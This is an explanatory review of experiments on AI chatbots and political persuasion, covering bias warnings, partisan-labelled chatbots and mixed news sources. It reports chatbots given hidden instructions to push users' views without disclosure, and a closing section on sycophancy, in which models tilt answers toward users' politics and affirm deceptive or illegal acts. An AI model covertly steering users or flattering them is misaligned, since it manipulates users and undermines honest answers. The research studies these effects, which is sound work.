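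Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was human. These people may have been harder to convince in general, so leaving them out could make the human label look more persuasive than it was. They were similar to the remaining participants in initial belief, age and education, but that doesn't rule out the problem.

Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become more wary of AI, especially on health. But *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) had already found distrust of AI in news. Its 2,011 American participants rated AI-attributed news as negatively as news from the other political side, and strongly preferred news from their own.

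An AI therefore seems to be more persuasive than a human when people see it as the more neutral of the two, and less persuasive when they see it as the less neutral. If so, convincing users that a chatbot is politically biased should make it less persuasive.

### Chatbots with an undisclosed lean

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how a chatbot that leans to one side affects users who haven't been warned about it. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to either a neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo or one with hidden instructions to lean left or right. Participants used the chatbot for help with two tasks, not to have a debate.

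In the first task, participants formed opinions on two obscure topics, one that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and one that liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife protection law). The table compares people who used a leaning chatbot with people from the same party who used the neutral one.

| Participants and topic | Left-leaning chatbot | Right-leaning chatbot |
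|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | Less support | More support |
| Republicans, conservative topic | Less support | No clear difference |
| Democrats, liberal topic | No clear difference | Less support |
| Republicans, liberal topic | No clear difference | Less support |

Democrats became more favourable to conservative topics after using the right-leaning chatbot, and Republicans became less favourable to them after using the left-leaning one. The left-leaning chatbot had no extra effect on liberal topics because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in the liberal direction.

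These results are weak evidence about firm political beliefs. Many participants did not know what the topics were, and 81% of first messages asked the chatbot to explain the topic. These participants had few prior opinions to defend and probably didn't know where their party stood. In Cohen's welfare experiments, by contrast, students learned the parties' positions before forming an opinion.

In the second task, which was closer to ordinary politics, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They received the chatbot's comments on their plan and could then change it. The table shows the average change in each service's share for people whose chatbot leaned towards the other side.

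| Change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Democrats, right-leaning chatbot | Republicans, left-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Services for veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Everyone moved money towards the chatbot's priorities. But these are before-and-after changes, and people who used the neutral chatbot also changed their budgets. Democrats clearly differed from this neutral group only on education and veterans, and Republicans only on education and public safety.

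The left- and right-leaning chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. For example, the right-leaning chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the left-leaning one talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. This kind of bias can be hard to see because each statement may be reasonable on its own.

About 54% of the people who used a leaning chatbot recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the chatbot influenced these people and the others. There was some sign that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were harder to influence, but only on one of the tasks.

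Awareness of bias may still make a difference. The groups were small, so Fisher and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also reported the bias after the conversation, and those who noticed it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. To test whether awareness matters, researchers need to tell a randomly chosen group about the bias before the conversation.

### Warnings that ChatGPT favours the other party

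DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, did this in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. They asked about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject:

- The federal government should cut spending when money is short, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Each job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a citizen.
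- Trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American products makes the country wealthier.

For each topic, participants chose between this statement and one closer to the economists' view, then rated their agreement from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned each person a topic on which they held the misconception at least moderately. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three exchanges. Anyone who then switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

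Random assignment decided what people read before the conversation:

- *No warning.* They saw only a waiting screen.
- *A general notice.* It described ChatGPT as trained on diverse material and designed to be balanced, but not perfectly neutral.
- *A light party warning.* Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and might bias it against conservative positions. Democrats read that the data leaned right and might bias it against progressive ones.
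- *A strong party warning.* This added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had compared Trump to Hitler and donated to Democrats, and saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used true details about Altman to make the same chatbot look left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats. The chatbot had the same instructions in all four groups.

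| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception | Loss compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 points | – |
| General notice | About 1.17 | About 2% (not significant) |
| Light party warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong party warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The loss from the strong warning is the difference between the two shifts, divided by the shift without a warning:

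loss = (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.34 / 1.20 ≈ 28%

share that survived = 0.86 / 1.20 ≈ 72%

The 95% confidence interval for the loss in persuasion runs from 16% to 40%. Even at the upper end, people who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party shifted their views more than half as far as people who had read no warning. The strong warning, which added details about Altman, reduced persuasion little more than the light one.

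The 72% may be slightly too high. Everyone talked to the chatbot about their misconception, so each shift may include the kind of drift that complicates Walter's immigration experiment. If that drift were 0.20 points in every group, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the strong one. The strong warning would then have reduced the effect by 34%, leaving 66%, though the difference between the groups would still be 0.34 points.

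The warning had a larger relative effect on complete changes of mind, in which people ended with no agreement at all or switched to the economists' statement. Among people who had strongly agreed with their misconception, 34.4% changed their minds completely without a warning and 22.1% did so with the strong warning, a fall of 12.3 percentage points, or about 36%.

### What people did in the conversation

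People who distrust a chatbot might stop making an effort, dismiss its evidence or argue harder. DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for all three reactions in 2,010 conversations. They measured effort by how much each participant wrote. For the other two, they had another language model read pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. They used about 60 comparisons per conversation to rank all the conversations, much as chess ratings rank players from game results.

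People who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more. They showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive, although the measure of dismissal was the less reliable of the two.

After a party warning, people argued more and were harder to persuade. This fits Tomaino's account, since his participants argued less with an AI and were easier to persuade. But neither result proves that arguing causes the resistance. Someone who finds a chatbot's evidence unconvincing will object more, and the warning may have made the evidence less convincing.

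Arguing back more didn't stop people who were warned from learning either. Their views still shifted by most of the amount that unwarned people's did, whereas Taber and Lodge would have expected the arguing to harden them.

People who read the strong warning also rated the conversation as 0.31 SD less persuasive and were 0.20 SD less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again. Over time, that reluctance could matter more than the 28%, because an argument has no effect on someone who avoids the conversation. The experiment can't show whether people would avoid such conversations, since everyone had to take part in one.

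### Whether Democrats and Republicans reacted differently

Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings increased this suspicion in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant.

The strong warning reduced persuasion in both parties. The reduction was larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). DiGiuseppe and Robison had too few people in each party to detect a moderate difference, so this is not evidence that the parties react alike. They also found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility towards the other party.

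The effect on polarisation could depend on who hears the warnings. Suppose supporters of both parties start with the same misconception, but only one party's leaders attack the chatbot. If the averages above held, the unwarned party's supporters would move 1.20 points towards the economists' view and the warned party's 0.86. This would open a gap of 0.34 points between them, even though the chatbot had persuaded both sides.

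### Warnings that don't mention a party

People may resist a chatbot because it seems to be on the other side, or because they realise it is trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (September 2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reported two experiments with 3,208 Americans on warnings that chatbots may try to persuade. They told people that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue. The warnings did not mention a party.

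In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. One question was whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The model argued against each person's initial view, but took a randomly chosen side with people near the middle. Some people in the second experiment learned in advance which side the model would take.

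| | Reduction in the shift, on a 0–100 scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general warning | 1.81 points | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 3.23 points | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Experiment 2, general warning and the model's side | 3.50 points | 0.06 to 6.93 |

The effect of the general warning in the second experiment just missed significance (p = 0.053). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the shift by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

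The 48% figure depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each issue or style of argument and then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.06, while the average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, with a very wide margin of error. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives only 24%. This is a reason to treat "about half" as approximate, though 24% isn't a better estimate, because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

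A warning about persuasion therefore seems to work at least as well as a warning about party. But the 48% and the 28% come from different topics, models and participants, and nobody has compared the two warnings in one randomised experiment. Arguments about housing or family values may also be easier to discount than evidence about tax revenue.

The wording of the warnings may also matter. The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't mention a party either, and it had almost no effect. It said that ChatGPT might be imperfect but stressed that its makers tried to keep it balanced, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning gave people a reason to suspect a motive. Lu and colleagues found that people tend to see an AI as less intent on persuading them than a human source, so a warning that removes this impression may also remove some of the AI's advantage.

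If that is right, a party warning may work partly by raising the same suspicion that any hidden motive would raise. For example, a warning that ChatGPT's owner sells rental property might also weaken the chatbot's case against rent control, for both Democrats and Republicans.

### How much the party cue decides

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that, on average, a chatbot still persuaded people who thought it favoured the other party. Suspicion of bias mattered, but less than the argument did. These results count against the view that partisans respond only to the messenger's side. If that view were right, the chatbot would have persuaded nobody or pushed people away.

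A warning about the source mattered more than earlier research on party leaders would suggest. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, a party leader's opposition didn't make an argument less persuasive. The two results are compatible because a leader's position is a separate reason to hold an opinion, whereas a warning about the source is a reason to doubt the argument itself.

The source of an argument may matter less when people can judge the argument for themselves. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, counterarguments that used evidence and a respectful tone made people more open to other views. Whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or of an opposing one made no significant difference. This result also counts against the idea that people only look at the party, although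 being more open to other views isn't the same as changing one's mind.

Conflict can make the loss larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison compare their result with an experiment by Jin Woo Kim on information about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama. The information moved opinions by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when Kim first reinforced people's party identities and then presented the information uncivilly. A chatbot that users find both partisan and rude might therefore lose more than 28% of its effect, although nobody has tested that combination here.

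The economic topics also help explain why the argument still had an effect. Whether tax cuts pay for themselves is largely a question about what happens to revenue. A Republican can accept that they don't and still support her party's policy because she thinks people should keep more of what they earn. In Guess and Coppock's experiment on capital punishment, evidence likewise changed beliefs about deterrence more than support for the penalty.

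Some of the six topics involve values as well as facts. Whether the government should cut spending when money is short depends partly on what people want from government, and "trade deficits are bad" is a judgement as well as a prediction. But on all six, the chatbot could appeal to a broad consensus among economists. On abortion or the right level of immigration, no group of experts can settle the question, and people may rely more on whether they trust the speaker.

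The experiments by Orchinik and Rand come closer to such questions, and people still shifted their views after a warning, though by less. But these experiments didn't present the chatbot as a supporter of the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison did suggest that the chatbot took a political side, but they compared a warning of out-party bias only with no warning or a general notice. They never told participants that ChatGPT favoured the participant's own party, and it always argued against the participant's view. The experiment by Kim, Seckin and colleagues tests whether an own-party label makes disagreement easier to accept.

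## June 2026: chatbots whose party and position do not match

Most people expect to agree with a supporter of their own party (a *co-partisan*) and disagree with a supporter of the other party (an *out-partisan*). Before Kim and colleagues introduced their chatbot, participants guessed how much each party's supporters would agree with their own view on an issue. On average, they placed co-partisans 13 points from themselves on a 0–100 scale and out-partisans 55 points away. If talking to an out-partisan leaves people more hostile, the cause could therefore be the other person's party, the disagreement or both.

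These causes are hard to separate with human partners, because researchers would need many Democrats and Republicans who hold views unusual for their party and can all argue in the same tone. A chatbot can speak for either party and take either position. Kim and colleagues used one to test *expectation violation*, the idea that political contact reduces polarisation most when it breaks the link people expect between party and opinion.

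### Four versions of one conversation

The experiment began in September 2025 with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans, and went as follows:

1. Participants chose the issue that mattered most to their vote for president, such as the economy, immigration or abortion, and wrote a few sentences giving their position.
2. GPT-4.1 condensed this into one sentence beginning "I believe", which they could correct.
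3. They rated their agreement with the sentence from 0 to 100, and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. They also rated their warmth towards each party.
4. Random assignment decided which party the chatbot would speak for and whether it would agree with them.
5. The chatbot, also GPT-4.1, replied to what they had written, and the conversation continued for up to four exchanges.
6. They answered the questions about the issue and the parties again.

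One participant was a Democrat who opposed American tariff policy. The table gives invented examples of the arguments each version of the chatbot might have made to this person.

| | Agrees with the participant | Disagrees with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks for Democrats | Tariffs raise prices for working families. | Tariffs protect union jobs. |
| Speaks for Republicans | Tariffs are a tax, and the government should leave trade alone. | Tariffs bring factories back to America. |

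Every conversation opened with a fixed formula, such as "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." In everyday life, a Democrat would mostly meet Democrats who agree and Republicans who disagree, so party and position change together. With all four versions of the chatbot, researchers can compare conversations that differ only in party or only in position. For example, the two agreeing chatbots take the same position but speak for different parties.

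### Feelings changed but positions did not

The table compares the other three groups with people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. All figures are in points, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | Disagreeing co-partisan | Agreeing out-partisan | Disagreeing out-partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −3.12 | −5.29 | −3.02 |
| Warmth towards own party | −2.28 | −1.03 | −0.74 (n.s.) |
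| Warmth towards the other party | +0.86 (n.s.) | +4.27 | +2.28 |
| Perceived issue polarisation | −4.62 | −9.64 | −0.93 (n.s.) |
| Perceived distance from own party | +5.36 | +1.00 (n.s.) | +0.83 (n.s.) |
| Perceived distance from the other party | −2.18 | −11.30 | −1.36 (n.s.) |
| Extremity of own position | −1.37 (n.s.) | +1.05 (n.s.) | −0.71 (n.s.) |

Affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. The out-partisan chatbot that agreed with users lowered it by about 11%, and the co-partisan chatbot that disagreed with them lowered it by about 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 3.6 to 7.0 points for the agreeing out-partisan chatbot and roughly 1.5 to 4.7 points for the two disagreeing chatbots.

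The chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with users also reduced perceived issue polarisation by about a fifth. If the Democrat in the example had guessed that Democrats would rate her statement against tariffs at 85 and Republicans at 35, she might put Republicans at 45 after the conversation, which would narrow the gap from 50 points to 40.

We can't tell whether participants' guesses about the gap between the parties became more accurate, because participants rated sentences they had written themselves and nobody knows how members of each party would rate them. Americans usually overestimate the gap, so a smaller guess is probably closer to the truth. But the other-party chatbot that agreed with participants claimed to speak for "many Republicans" or "many Democrats" whatever the participant believed, even if few people in that party shared the view.

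No version of the chatbot clearly changed how extreme people's positions were, and an own-party label didn't clearly make disagreement easier to accept. A disagreeing chatbot moderated people's positions by 1.37 points when it had their own party's label and by 0.71 points when it had the other party's, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. In contrast, warnings that a chatbot is biased make its counterarguments less persuasive.

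Exploratory subgroup analyses found some changes that the average does not show. Among people who talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, Democrats became more moderate by 2.6 points, and those who discussed something other than the economy became more moderate by 2.8 points. People who discussed the economy with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them became more extreme by 3.6 points, perhaps because support from an unexpected side made them more confident.

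The experiment is also weak evidence that counterarguments fail in general. For the chatbot that shared the participant's party but disagreed with their position, the confidence interval includes up to 3 points of moderation, which overlaps with the 2.5 to 4 points that Argyle and colleagues found. The researchers had told the chatbot to keep its messages short and hadn't told it to change the participant's mind about the issue.

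In this experiment, the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with users changed how they felt about the two parties, but its arguments barely changed users' positions. Argyle and colleagues found nearly the reverse with chatbots that had no party label. A chatbot could therefore reduce hostility between the parties without changing users' positions.

### Whether cooling towards one's own party is an improvement

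After people talked to a chatbot that supported the other party but agreed with them, their affective polarisation fell, and about four fifths of the fall came from feeling warmer towards the other party. After talking to a chatbot that supported their own party but disagreed with them, people mainly felt cooler towards their own party.

Participants began by rating their own party at 74 and the other party at 27, on average. A chatbot that shared their party but argued against their views lowered their rating of their own party, but did not clearly raise their rating of the other.

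Weaker attachment to one's own party could still have some benefits. The students in Cohen's study favoured whichever welfare policy their party backed, and people less attached to their party might pay more attention to what a policy does. Someone who meets a fellow supporter who disagrees with the party may also realise, correctly, that it is less united than it seems.

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether cooling makes people less reliant on party cues. They found no effect of any chatbot on support for political violence or for undemocratic tactics against the other party, but most answers were already below 20 out of 100, so there was little room for them to fall. Without evidence of wider benefits, the result for the chatbot that shared the user's party but disagreed with them is better described as weaker attachment to one's own party than as better relations between the parties.

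### Whether broken expectations explain the results

To test their theory directly, Kim and colleagues averaged the two conversations that defy expectations and subtracted the average of the two that confirm them. For affective polarisation, the agreeing co-partisan counts as zero because it is the baseline:

(−3.12 − 5.29) / 2 − (0 − 3.02) / 2 ≈ −2.69

The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.89 to −1.49. The same calculation for perceived issue polarisation gives −6.67.

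This test was exploratory, but it is close to the main preregistered question, which was whether the effect of disagreement depends on the chatbot's party. Disagreement lowered affective polarisation by 3.12 points with a co-partisan chatbot, but with an out-partisan chatbot it left polarisation 2.27 points higher than agreement did. The difference between these effects is 5.39 points, exactly twice the exploratory result, which is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

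It is less clear that broken expectations caused the pattern. A simpler explanation is that people like those who agree with them and extend some of that feeling to the party the chatbot speaks for. A Republican chatbot that agreed with a Democrat would then make her warmer towards Republicans, and a Democratic chatbot that disagreed with her would make her cooler towards Democrats, even if neither surprised her.

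Comparing people by what they expected could help tell the explanations apart. If surprise matters, an agreeing out-partisan should have the largest effect on people who had guessed that the other party's position was furthest from their own. Kim and colleagues collected those guesses before the conversation but compared subgroups only by topic and party.

The theory does not easily explain the result for the out-partisan chatbot that disagreed with users. Most Democrats expect a Republican to disagree with them, yet affective polarisation fell almost as much as it did with a co-partisan chatbot that disagreed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's civility may partly explain this, since they had told it to remain respectful. They also argue that an opponent can defy expectations by being unusually warm or reasonable. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because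 almost any pleasant conversation with an opponent could then count as a violation of expectations.

### An extra instruction and unnoticed disagreement

Another possible explanation is the chatbots' instructions. Early versions of the chatbots had been too accommodating when asked to disagree, so Kim and colleagues told the disagreeing chatbots that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other, and instructed them to correct this misperception. The agreeing chatbots had no such instruction.

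Disagreeing chatbots therefore differed from agreeing ones in more than their position. When people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party decided that they were further from that party than they had thought, they may have been responding to the disagreement itself or to the chatbot's direct statement that Democrats or Republicans hold varied views. The disagreeing chatbot from the other party may have seemed friendlier because it stressed common ground.

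Comparing chatbots with the same stance avoids this problem, because only the party differs. When the chatbots agreed with the participant, changing the party from the participant's own to the other lowered affective polarisation by 5.29 points, the largest effect in the experiment. When they disagreed, changing the party made a difference of only 0.10 points.

Many participants also failed to notice that a chatbot disagreed with them. In a check before the experiment, the chatbot kept to its assigned role in 97 of 100 simulated replies. But when Kim and colleagues asked participants whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, the share who gave the intended answer varied widely:

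| Chatbot | Recognised its stance |
|---|---|
| Agreeing co-partisan | 96.5% |
| Agreeing out-partisan | 81.5% |
| Disagreeing out-partisan | 62.8% |
| Disagreeing co-partisan | 53.6% |

Among the 1,456 people who recognised the stance, the disagreeing out-partisan chatbot's effect on affective polarisation shrank from 3.02 points to 1.81 and was no longer statistically significant. The agreeing out-partisan chatbot's effect grew to 6.15 points, and the disagreeing co-partisan chatbot's effect stayed at about 3.1.

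Kim and colleagues are therefore cautious about the disagreeing out-partisan chatbot. However, the check removes 46% of the people who talked to a disagreeing co-partisan chatbot and only 3.5% of those who talked to an agreeing one, so random assignment no longer makes the remaining groups comparable. People who notice polite disagreement may be more attentive, or quicker to feel opposed. The smaller estimate also doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

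### The missing comparison group

Everyone in this experiment had a political conversation, so the differences between groups may partly reflect a rise in polarisation among people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them.

Changes from each group's own starting point help show how large that rise was. These estimates come from a separate statistical model, so they don't exactly match the earlier table.

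| Chatbot | Change in affective polarisation | Change in perceived issue polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing co-partisan | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Disagreeing co-partisan | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Agreeing out-partisan | −3.0 | −8.2 |
| Disagreeing out-partisan | −0.9 | +0.2 |

Affective polarisation rose after people talked to a chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them. That rise accounts for about two thirds of the apparent benefit of each disagreeing chatbot, and for over a third of the benefit of the chatbot that agreed with them but supported the other party. Ordinary drift between a person's two answers may also have contributed to these changes.

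Another project included such groups. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, randomly assigned 679 Democrats to three groups. The first spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical Republican about environmental policy, the second debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, and the third played the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, compared with 17.0 for the second and 17.1 for the third, a difference of almost 0.6 SD.

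This makes it more likely that talking to an out-partisan chatbot can warm people towards the other party, and that the warming Kim and colleagues saw was not just a product of their baseline. The 12-point difference isn't directly comparable with their 4.27 points, because participants in this experiment were trying to learn what Republicans think instead of discussing their own opinions. The experiment also included only Democrats.

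It also suggests how an opponent can surprise people without agreeing with them. In a related study of 500 people from both parties, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that Democrats thought Republicans opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. The Republican chatbot was less favourable to such products than real Republicans, scoring 3.08 on a 5-point scale against their 3.73. But its position was closer to the truth than Democrats' guesses, so talking to it still corrected them.

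People whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer toward the other side. This fits the idea that learning something unexpected about that side matters, although nobody randomly assigned how much each person learned.

The chatbots also had some effect on behaviour. In another experiment, 1,069 people talked to a chatbot, then chose between spending three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party and three minutes thinking about their own death. After discussing immigration with an out-partisan chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs.

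### Democrats, Republicans and different topics

The two parties responded differently to Kim and colleagues' chatbots. The table gives the change in affective polarisation, again compared with an agreeing co-partisan.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing co-partisan | −5.05 | −1.04 (n.s.) |
| Agreeing out-partisan | −6.74 | −3.69 |
| Disagreeing out-partisan | −2.88 | −3.20 |

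Of the two chatbots that took unexpected positions, only the out-partisan that agreed with users clearly affected Republicans. Republicans also responded to the out-partisan that disagreed with them, which the theory doesn't predict. The chatbot's party therefore seems to have mattered more to Republicans than whether its position was surprising.

The disagreeing co-partisan chatbot lowered affective polarisation by 4.0 points more among Democrats than among Republicans (confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3). For the agreeing out-partisan chatbot, the difference between the parties was 3.1 points and could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues don't know why Republicans responded less to dissent within their party, but suggest that they may be more attached to it or more sceptical of AI, among other possibilities.

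The chatbot that agreed with users but supported the other party reduced both affective and perceived issue polarisation, whether or not people discussed the economy. The topic mattered more for the chatbot that disagreed with users but supported their party. It reduced perceived issue polarisation by 7.1 points on other topics, such as guns and immigration, but by only 0.9 points on the economy. People may be less surprised by economic disagreements within their own party.

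### What remained after a month

When participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, affective polarisation no longer differed significantly between the groups. The effect of the agreeing out-partisan chatbot had shrunk from 5.29 points to 1.23. Kim and colleagues noted that a two-point fall reverses about three years of growing animosity in the United States, but that comparison is not very informative for an effect that fades within weeks.

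Only one difference remained significant after a correction for the false positives that become likely when testing 21 differences at once. People who had talked to a co-partisan chatbot that disagreed with them still saw themselves as 3.89 points further from their own party than people in the baseline group did. The out-partisan chatbot that agreed with people may also have had a lasting effect, since those who had talked to it still felt 4.56 points closer to the other party's position, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

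The clearest lasting change was therefore that people felt more distant from their own party, not warmer towards the other. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that warmth towards the other party faded even sooner. In a new sample of Democrats, the effect fell from 0.46 SD straight after the conversation to 0.05 SD a week later, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Short-lived effects could mean that participants guessed the study's purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Kim and colleagues reply that all four groups did the same task, a political conversation with a chatbot that represented a party. To produce these results, participants would have had to guess which combination of party and position was expected to reduce polarisation, then adjust their answers to match. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which survey experiments gave much the same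 results whether or not participants knew what the researchers expected.

This defence is convincing for the disagreeing co-partisan, since few people would think the researchers wanted them to rate their own party lower, but less so for the agreeing out-partisan. Someone who has just had a friendly chat with a "Republican" and is then asked about Republicans could easily guess that the researchers want a warmer rating. The risk is even greater in the experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, where the other groups had talked about pets or played a game. Kim and colleagues accept that they can't rule the problem out, and treat their immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change.

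### Facts from sources on both sides

A chatbot can also send mixed party signals through the sources it cites. If right-leaning Fox News and left-leaning CNN report the same fact, a reader can't easily dismiss it as one side's claim. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, found some evidence that this helps.

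Around the 2024 presidential election, 1,265 people rated on a 5-point scale how far they believed factual statements about immigration, inflation, fuel or population, such as the claim that only ten states had gained population in 2023. After each rating, they saw three responses to the statement and rated it again. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the treatment group GPT-4o-mini wrote one of them.

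The model always gave the correct answer in a message of up to four sentences. It drew on articles from four left-leaning, three right-leaning and three centrist news outlets. Participants knew only that they might encounter a bot. On average, the treatment group moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for the control group.

Proma and colleagues also found that people moved further towards the truth in the 241 rounds where the model cited sources with mixed political leanings than in the 962 rounds where all its sources leaned the same way. They suggest that agreement between outlets on different sides weakens partisan resistance. In Cohen's earlier research, students similarly gave higher ratings to policies whose supporters seemed to be departing from their party's usual line.

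Random assignment decided whether people saw a message from the model, so the gain from 0.10 to 0.35 is good evidence that the messages worked. But the sources a message cited depended on which articles the search found and which outlets another program predicted the person would prefer, not on random assignment. People with broader tastes in news may have been easier to persuade whatever the sources. Some statements may also have been widely reported and easy to check, and a message with several sources may have contained more evidence.

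Kim and colleagues' comparisons don't have this weakness, because they randomly assigned which party each chatbot spoke for. Researchers could test mixed sources in the same way by showing everyone the same facts and randomly attributing them to Fox News, to CNN or to both.

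## 2025 to 2026: whether everyday chatbots challenge users or take their side

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which position the chatbot would take. People who ask ChatGPT about tariffs or a Senate race get whatever position the ordinary product takes, and many have already told it a lot about themselves. If it shifts its answers towards each user's politics, Democrats and Republicans will get different answers to the same question, and few will see a counterargument.

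### Why training can reward agreement

If you ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, it will probably agree that they are. If you ask whether they are getting shorter, it will probably agree with that too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses this example and attributes the habit partly to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common training method that works roughly like this:

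1. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences and give any answer a score.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

A chatbot can learn to agree with users even if nobody asks for agreement at any step of its training. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The scoring model will then give agreement a slightly higher score. Because training favours whatever scores higher, the chatbot may end up agreeing much more than 55% of the time.

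Good evidence suggests that people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that participants rated the agreeing answers as better and more trustworthy. These findings support the first step of the explanation, but they don't show that training on human approval shifts a chatbot's political answers, and some models behave in ways this account doesn't easily explain.

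### Stated opinions and political identity

Users can reveal their politics by giving an opinion or by saying what kind of person they are. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two separately on 13 models. They used 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short factual scenario with evidence for both sides. In one scenario, a city raises its minimum wage, and low-paid workers' hourly earnings rise by 20% while 12% of small businesses move to neighbouring areas.

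Each model commented on the scenarios in four conditions:

- *Baseline.* The model saw only the scenario.
- *Opinion only.* The user also argued for the left-leaning or right-leaning side, without revealing anything about themselves.
- *Identity only.* The model received a description of the user's political group, but no opinion about the scenario. There were nine groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", from a classification by the Pew Research Center.
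- *Both.* The model received the description and an opinion.

Three AI models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, rated each reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers averaged their ratings. The main measure was the change from the baseline:

stance shift = score with the user's information − baseline score

In one example, stricter air quality rules had increased investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. The user, a Faith and Flag Conservative, complained about the cost to local businesses. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, replied that the rules could feel like "an unfair burden", and the judges scored this reply +8.5. If the model's baseline reply had scored +1 (an invented figure), the stance shift would be 8.5 − 1 = +7.5.

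Fu and colleagues compared models by subtracting the shift for left-leaning users from the shift for right-leaning users. A model that moved 3 points right for conservatives and 3 points left for progressives would have a gap of 6 points.

| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models moved their answers towards the politics of the user's group. Kimi moved the most and Mistral the least. Llama responded most to stated opinions, while Qwen3-32B barely responded (1.1). Kimi moved away from stated opinions, giving more left-leaning answers to users who argued for the right.

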